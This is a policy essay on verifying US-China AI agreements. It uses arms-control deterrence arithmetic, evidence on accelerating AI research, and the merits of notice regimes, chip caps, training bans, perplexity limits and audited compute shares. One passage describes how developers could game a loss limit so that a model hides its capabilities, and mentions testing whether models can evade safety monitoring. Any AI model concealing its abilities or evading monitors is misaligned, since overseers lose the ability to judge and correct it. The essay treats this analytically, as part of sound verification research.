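When the prize is small and the penalty is large (*G* = 1, *L* = 4), *p* needs to exceed only 20%, but it must exceed 90% when the prize is large and the penalty is small (*G* = 9, *L* = 1). A larger penalty can offset a larger prize if it grows in proportion, so when *G* is 9, *L* must be 36 to bring the requirement back down to 20%.

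A cheater counts as caught here only if the other side finds out before the cheater has secured its gain, is confident enough to act, and then acts. If the other side detects 80% of violations in time but responds to only half of those, *p* is 40%.

Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimate of *p*. A satellite that Moscow and Beijing don't know about can't deter them from cheating, even if it might detect a violation, so the secrecy that protects intelligence sources also weakens premise 5.

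### The safety margin in SALT

By the 1970s each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads. Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviets might secretly deploy 100 extra missiles, but Moscow would have gained little from them, because American submarines and bombers could still have retaliated.

A working nationwide missile defence would have given a cheater a much bigger advantage, since it might have weakened the other side's retaliation. But it would have taken years to build. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, only one part of such a defence, about four years before it was due to operate.

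The Soviets also stood to lose if the agreements collapsed, because the United States could then build its own missile defences, with a richer economy to pay for them.

SALT was therefore probably much closer to the 20% requirement than to the 90% one. Even the pessimistic calculation based on Perry's study gives American intelligence a 75% chance of catching a secret programme. Both the 75% and the 20% are rough, but they are far enough apart that the conclusion could hold despite large errors in both. Much of what people credit to satellites was due to the size of the arsenals, which made it safe for satellites to miss some cheating.

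### How a shorter timetable changes the odds

If monitoring has a 5% chance each month of exposing a secret programme, the chance of exposing it within *n* months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Time before the cheating pays off | Chance of exposure by then |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 91% |
| 2 years | 71% |
| 1 year | 46% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 3 months | 14% |

The same monitoring would deter cheating even for the big prize if the programme took four years, but not even for the small prize if it took three months. A 90% chance of detection within six months would require a monthly chance of about 32%.

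The best evidence on how fast frontier AI is now advancing comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI.

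METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the same analysis gave only 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

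In the example above, if a project that used to take a year now takes six months, the chance of exposing it in time drops from 46% to 26%. But a small hidden project might not speed up that much, because it would be short of chips.

The cause of the acceleration is as much a problem for premise 4 as its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A foreign analyst tracking the growth of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have seen no sign of the acceleration. Watching the company's products would have helped only a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying pace.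 The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading.

Even people with access were slow to agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. That judgement appeared almost four months after that date. METR only started work in August and was not acting as an alarm system, so a permanent team would presumably be quicker. A foreign intelligence service with no access would probably be slower.

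### Would a lead be decisive or brief?

Time matters less if a cheater can do little with a lead. The case that AI belongs near the 90% requirement starts from the idea that AI progress could feed on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Training compute also contributes to progress, so for overall progress to double through better methods alone, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding them, then

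speed-up in methods = (speed-up in labour)^0.5,

so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out faster when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

She thinks this could compound, with better models speeding up work on their successors. If it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view after reading METR's assessment. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put even odds on this happening before 2029.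 Their own model had given less than a 4% chance to the pace that METR's figures implied for November, which is a reason to take the news seriously and to be cautious about relying on their models.

A lead of the same length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart. If progress doubles in speed, the follower is still six months behind, but those six months now contain a year's worth of progress at the old speed. If progress speeds up tenfold, they contain five years' worth. A government in the lead might use that time to do something its rival could not undo, such as finding a way to disable the rival's nuclear forces. The possible gain from cheating would then be enormous.

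The opposing view is that rivals copy AI advances too quickly for this to happen. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in cyber abilities, and distillation lets developers imitate a rival's model. Theft could be even quicker. Lifland and colleagues themselves think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the model weights. A lead can't matter much for long if the rival soon has the same weights, although the side with more chips could still run more copies.

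Rivals have quickly copied AI models, but mostly ones that companies sold or published. A cheater would keep its model secret and give outsiders no access, so a rival would have no outputs to imitate, and wouldn't look for the weights if it didn't know the model existed. Erasing a hidden lead would therefore probably take longer than these cases suggest. However, better software changes the balance between two nuclear powers only after a country turns it into weapons, factories or intelligence, and that could take longer than the research did.

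Nobody has yet turned a lead in AI into a lasting advantage over a major power, which supports the view that leads are brief. But nearly all of that experience comes from before AI was doing much of the research, and METR's findings suggest that period is ending.

### Iklé's question

If a government detects a violation and does nothing, *L* is zero. The required value of *p* is then *G* ÷ *G*, or 100%, however small *G* is.

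In a January 1961 article called "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that the debate over arms control was preoccupied with detecting violations. He argued that even a very high probability of detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

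Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, sorted the possible consequences of detected cheating into world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military measures that go further. He had little faith in world opinion, because people soon forget violations. He also thought that merely restoring the situation without an agreement was a weak deterrent. A cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it would win if nobody noticed and be no worse off if somebody did. To deter cheating, the injured country had to be visibly willing to spend more on defence and to risk a fiercer arms race.

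The Soviets kept building the Krasnoyarsk radar for four years after the Americans found it. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who had advised the SALT negotiators, complained that Americans were quibbling over the legal details of Soviet violations when they should have been debating the state of their own forces.

Roberts thought that governments had acquired better tools by 2001. For example, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea during its nuclear crisis in the 1990s. But Roberts observed that countries that aren't threatened by a violation have little interest in punishing it, and that some find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

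Iklé also predicted that an injured government might hold back to protect policies it cared about more. Something like this happened in 2025, when the United States refrained from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a fragile trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A president might react more strongly to a breach of an AI deal than to spying, but Beijing could still reasonably conclude that Washington sometimes holds back when trade is at stake.

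### Ending one's own restraint

The simplest response to cheating is to stop complying. A government can do this at once, without allies or public proof. How much it hurts the cheater depends on how much the cheater valued the deal.

A government might value mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4 and a race by both sides at 1. It would gain 1 by cheating unnoticed and lose 2 if the deal ended, so a detection chance above 33% would deter it. If it instead valued a race by both sides as much as the deal, *L* would be zero and the threat of ending the deal would not deter it. Iklé's "tails we're even" describes only this second attitude, because a government that fears an uncontrolled race has a lot to lose when one starts.

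A party that resumes work after catching a cheater still starts behind. Suppose the cheater's secret laboratory has a tenth of its rival's chips and progresses at about 35% of the rival's speed before the pause. After a year, the cheater has made about 4.2 months of progress at the rival's old speed, while the rival has made none. If the rival then restarts in full and the cheater keeps using only its secret laboratory, the rival catches up in about six and a half months (4.2 ÷ 0.65). But if the cheater also uses its legal chips, both progress at full speed and the gap remains.

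Pacing is easier to defend this way than a complete halt, because the side that keeps the deal still makes progress. Even at half its old speed, it would progress faster than the hidden laboratory throughout. It would lose this advantage if the cheater had a much larger hidden effort or a method that the other side lacked.

### Trade pressure

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. They propose the threat as a way to get China to sign, but a threat of economic harm could also add to *L* afterwards if Washington kept it in reserve for a breach.

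A country can threaten to withhold AI chips only while it still supplies them. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200, according to Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*. Such sales create a dependence that Washington could later exploit, but they also give China chips that would keep working after a cut-off. The tighter controls of November 2026 slow China down now, but they reduce the supply that Washington could threaten to cut off later.

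Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in early December, describes a choice between making deals with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, with a middle path more likely. A middle path can deter cheating only if Beijing can tell in advance which behaviour would bring stricter controls. If controls tighten and loosen with the trade talks, a new restriction won't look like a penalty for cheating on an AI deal.

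Trade pressure is also slow. A country that has stockpiled chips might not feel a cut-off for a year or more, by which time it could have finished a secret project. China can also retaliate. During 2025 the US and Chinese governments rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions, then negotiated to roll them back. Beijing would consider how much carrying out the threat would probably hurt the United States when deciding whether to believe it.

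### The threat of sabotage

Sabotage can both punish a state for cheating and deny it the advantage it sought. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that rivals already deter each other this way, because a state that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI must assume that others will disable its project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it could produce a stalemate without lengthy treaty negotiations.

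According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rivals could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat is credible, a government can respond late and still succeed, because it only has to strike before the project finishes, not catch up with the cheater.

Sabotage can't make up for poor detection, because an attacker must first find the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability would require each side to have enough visibility as well as the ability to sabotage. An attacker could disrupt a huge new data centre during its long construction, but forbidden research in an ordinary data centre is harder to find. A copied model may also survive the destruction of the building where it was trained.

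False alarms are also more dangerous when a government might respond by attacking a rival's data centres, because it can't undo an attack on an honest state, whereas asking for an explanation does little harm. Under the invented figures used earlier, about 70% of intelligence alarms concern an honest state.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security and AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, governments could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. American companies already have good reason to strengthen their defences, which also protect them against theft. A threat of sabotage may be believable as a last resort against a project that endangers a nuclear power's survival, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over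 a training run slightly above the limit.

### Why the leader and the laggard calculate differently

A leader in AI worries first about losing its lead. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. A leading country has the same reason to insist on checks before it signs a deal.

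Once both sides have stopped, though, the leader may be the more dangerous cheater. Its secret work would extend its lead from the first day, while a laggard would first have to catch up. A country seven months behind, working in secret at 35% of full speed, would need 20 months to catch up. That would give the leader's intelligence services a long time to find the project, although stealing the leader's work could shorten that time considerably.

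The leader also loses less if the deal collapses, because it restarts the race in front. Suppose *G* is 4 and *L* is 1 for the leader, while *G* is 2 and *L* is 3 for the laggard. To deter cheating, the laggard then needs to catch the leader more than 80% of the time, while the leader needs to catch the laggard more than 40% of the time. China's easier access to information about American data centres would offset part of this difference.

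The National Institute for Public Policy has the opposite fear, that China would speed up while everyone else slowed down. That is realistic if China could hide an effort large enough to overtake, or if the deal let it catch up legally before it cheated. The second is a real possibility if, as Goldstein and Salib assume, China refuses permanent second place. Any deal it signs will then probably let it approach the common ceiling, shrinking the 20-month cushion. Once China had caught up, each side would need to detect the other's cheating about equally quickly.

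### Facts that would settle the question

Some of the disagreement about leads should resolve soon. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR found nothing yet holding Anthropic back, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still do so. If progress is still running at about twice the old rate after mid-2028, the case for a rapidly compounding lead will look much weaker. If the rate has doubled again by then, it will be hard to argue that several months of warning is enough.

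Knowing how long rivals take to reproduce a method its inventor has kept secret would also help. AI companies could estimate this by comparing the dates on which each began using the same technique. They have commercial reasons not to share those dates, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. A government could require companies to give the dates to a group of security-cleared officials, without publishing the techniques.

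Daley has proposed exercises in which one American team hides a computing project from another. These could measure warning time if the teams recorded both whether the project was discovered and how many weeks that took. Discovery after 30 weeks would be early enough for a programme that takes two years, but too late for one that takes six months.

No exercise can show whether a lead would let one country disarm a nuclear rival, because the relevant systems don't exist yet and neither government would let the other test its defences. Governments will have to guess at *G*, and a cautious government will guess high. They have more control over *L*. Before signing, Washington and Beijing could each decide which discoveries would end their restraint, who would make that decision and how many days it would take, and tell the other side enough about these plans to be believed.

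## Which AI agreements partial verification could support

Washington and Beijing have to decide what they are promising before they can decide how to respond to cheating. Proposals for AI agreements range from giving notice before each large training run to banning most training, and verifying them requires very different evidence. For each proposal, a government can ask what it would have to observe, how much of that it could see from outside, and whether the part it couldn't see could defeat the deal.

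| Agreement | What a government must observe | Visible from outside | Hidden | Could the hidden part defeat the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of very large training runs | Which runs start, and how large they are | Sites big enough for such a run | What the chips there are doing | Probably not |
| Cap on large data centres or total chips | Buildings, power, chip production and imports | Most large sites, rough chip totals | Chip types, some smaller sites | Only if one secret model would be decisive |
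| Ban on training above a low threshold | Clusters of a few hundred chips, and research | Almost nothing | Most possible violations | Yes, without inspectors |
| Limits on the pace of AI research | Models, code and the job each chip is doing | Total computing capacity | How developers use it | Yes, without auditors |

### Advance notice of very large training runs

In Daley's test case, countries would declare their largest training runs but could still carry them out. He says this agreement would be weaker than a cap but still useful, because the warning makes surprises less damaging while both sides continue to develop AI.

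His version depends on access. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if it found a discrepancy.

A lighter version could drop all this and leave each government to check the other's notices with its own intelligence. If China announced a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a named site, American analysts could check whether the site had close to the 450 MW that such a run needs on H100s. But they couldn't tell whether a second site of the same size, supposedly serving customers, was doing an undeclared run.

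The lighter deal could survive that gap because neither side would be holding back its own AI in return for the notices. A government that missed an undeclared run would be in roughly the same position as without the agreement. The cheater would gain little, so even a modest chance of exposure might deter it. The main danger is that a government expecting notices could cut back its intelligence work or emergency planning.

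Outside checks would work only for a high threshold, but the training runs that matter are getting smaller. The two governments could also agree to announce runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, accepting that satellites could not check those notices, because announcing a run is a much smaller concession than giving it up. They could send the notices through the channel they set up in September for AI incidents.

Daley treats the two-country deal as a simplification, because a working system would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. At minimum, the notices would have to cover a company's training runs abroad, or a Chinese developer could avoid the rule by renting chips in Thailand.

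### A cap on data centres or chips

A cap would require each side to give something up, so a missed violation would do more harm. The easiest cap to check would copy the Interim Agreement's freeze on new launchers. After an agreed date, neither country would start building a data centre above, say, 100 MW. If a photograph showed new foundations on that scale, the other country would have reason to ask questions. It would also have some time to respond, since construction usually takes at least a year.

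A limit on the total number of chips is harder to check. Suppose a country has 20 sites of equal size, and analysts' estimates for each are typically off by 50%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 11% (50% ÷ √20). But if analysts have misjudged which chip the country's main supplier is shipping, every estimate could be wrong in the same direction, and the total would be off by 50% too.

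The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent for limiting an agreement to what can be verified without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which required inspections. Both countries kept testing underground, and work on better training methods would likewise continue under a cap on chips.

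A freeze would also leave each country with the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could break out quickly by turning those chips to forbidden work. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. But that would also end most legal uses of AI, so a freeze is much more likely to be acceptable. A freeze would work better for a deal meant to preserve a rough balance than for one meant to stop a single dangerous model.

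### A ban above a low threshold

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 H100s and 0.45 MW. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $10 million. A satellite has little chance of identifying a project that small.

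The draft therefore relies on physical control of the chips. Governments would locate existing chips, using supply records, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, six months to reach 10²³, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The rule would make a forbidden run on one small cluster very slow, though a cheater could try to connect several clusters.

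A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP in a monitored facility would have to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

The thresholds are low partly to provide a safety margin. Several existing models already exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. If a dangerous model required 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would have to exceed the 10²⁴ limit a hundredfold, using about 32,000 H100s instead of 320, which would leave much more evidence. The size of the nuclear arsenals gave SALT a similar margin.

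Better training methods would use up the margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a hundredfold margin lasts about four years. If it falls sixfold, the margin lasts about two and a half. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, but this restriction is the hardest part to verify. One of its checks is to look for unfamiliar techniques in the code of permitted runs, since these would be evidence of forbidden research. A secret laboratory would not submit its code, so this check would catch only people who brought forbidden methods into a monitored facility.

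A ban that shut down whole data centres would be easier to check from outside than one that stopped only training. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, the LessWrong user David (in Somerville) (2026) says that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check. He describes himself as a non-expert, but the point is sound. A large data centre that has shut down gives off little heat and no water vapour, whereas one that has only stopped training looks much the same as before. However, a shutdown would also cut off customers' AI services.

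Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty and propose reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### Limits on pretraining loss

The other way to slow AI is to limit the progress of research directly. One proposal would limit pretraining loss. For a test text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

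where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale, and log-perplexity is another name for loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures to start the process. He expects more "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68–0.7. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

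Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because loss also reflects efficiency gains.

But a rival can't measure loss from outside, because the test requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and customers normally see only the finished product. Even with access, loss per token can't be compared directly across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two equally good models read the same passage, one as 100 tokens and the other as 130, the second has a loss per token about 23% lower. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since auditors could calculate the loss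 per character instead.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. Developers usually want their models to score well on tests, but under this limit they would want a high loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be highly capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would spot this trick quickly, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

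Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is useful for research but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. As Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, a loss limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that developers would respond by training smaller models with more, and possibly less safe, reinforcement learning.

He would use three other measurements: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. His alternative covers more of what matters, but it needs at least as much access.

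The recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss figures might also give auditors little time to work. A limit set 0.05 below the current frontier would have been more than two years away at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but is less than four months away at the new rate of 0.156. (According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact.)

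### Audited shares of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes instead to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on what data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify them.

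In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% serving customers. Pacing cuts the research share to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

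Tadepalli's formula for research progress gives a rough idea of the slowdown. If a company cuts its research compute from 64% to 15% of the total and its labour stays the same, its methods improve about half as fast ((15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52).

Companies would have an incentive to disguise capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute under other labels were really used for capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit the boundary between the categories is hard to define.

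They also say that their basic procedure isn't robust enough for companies under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its methods would improve about 16% faster than the cap was meant to allow. A government could probably accept that under the adequacy standard.

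In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes checking what known chips are doing from checking that there are no hidden ones. He argues that nearly every pacing rule needs both checks, because a developer could break the rule on chips the auditors don't know about.

The same applies to a deployment lag, which would let developers use only models above a certain age for AI research. Amodei has proposed a version, according to Faisal. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. To verify a lag, an auditor would have to check that none of a company's internal jobs was running a model newer than the lag allows.

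All this is easier within one country. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel with penalties for misreporting, and an American court can impose those penalties on an American company. No court could penalize the Chinese or American government in the same way, and each government would hesitate to share logs of its companies' code, data and users with the other.

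Some of the benefit doesn't require China's agreement, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. China would therefore slow down somewhat too, though perhaps not enough to reassure a government worried about losing its lead.

### What inside access could add

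Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think a state can learn the broad outlines of another state's investments in chips and power on its own. It would need the other state's cooperation to get reliable detail about what the chips are doing.

The Oxford report rates rules about data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In one possible scheme, engineers would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and the two governments would create a separate data centre that both had verified. This separate centre could examine evidence that neither side was willing to show the other directly, because it could run computations without revealing the private data involved.

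The report reaches this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods may improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. But if training can move to small sites, verifiers have to find those sites before they can check them.

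The hardware may also come too late. Five years from the report's publication is 2030, while Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A deal signed before the hardware was ready would have to use human inspectors or limit things that outsiders can count.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about some less ambitious agreements. They think an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks can be verified today, provided the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient misuses that knowledge. Such an exchange would fit well with advance notice of training runs.

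### The 1972 clauses in an AI deal

The SALT clauses would best suit a notice agreement or a cap on large data centres. The ban on interfering with national technical means (NTM) could carry over almost unchanged for satellites, but Scher and colleagues' draft also counts cyber operations as NTM. If a treaty protected hacking as a form of monitoring, a laboratory that kept out a foreign intruder might be breaking it. The clause would be safer if it covered only satellites and other sensors outside the monitored country's territory.

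The clause against concealment would forbid a country to move data centres underground or cover their cooling equipment to hide them. The 1972 exception for current practices would let companies keep using designs with no visible fans, such as Amazon's. A stricter clause could require that the cooling units and substation at every new large data centre stay in view, much as the Soviets reportedly agreed to leave equipment beside silos that held MIRVs. It couldn't ban encryption, because ordinary commerce depends on it.

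The parties would also need a counting rule, like the one SALT II used for missiles with multiple warheads. They could assume that every large data centre is full of the country's best available chips, and calculate its computing power from its cooling capacity. Nobody would then have to prove which chips were in the building. But the rule would overcount sites with older chips, and it would give their owners a reason to upgrade, because better chips would not raise the count.

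A private forum like the Standing Consultative Commission could deal with ambiguous evidence, such as a new substation beside a supposedly half-empty building. It would have to work much faster than the Commission did. The Americans took about four years to accept the Soviet explanation for the extra silos, and a developer could train several generations of models in that time.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, June 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means (NTM) and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time and from an international institution 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution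 47% of the time.

The ten clauses are a small sample, largely from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the pattern may mainly reflect which countries had good satellites. The pattern also depends on which treaties the database includes and how it classifies them. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, between the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, has both kinds of clause. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty of a multilateral AI treaty that protects NTM, although they are right that it would be useful.

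One proposal for a treaty with many members is a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and inspect suspicious sites. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to demand inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The United States and China could start without such an organisation if each took responsibility for its own companies' computing abroad. They would still need help from the countries that host the chips, and those countries would not have promised to refrain from concealment.
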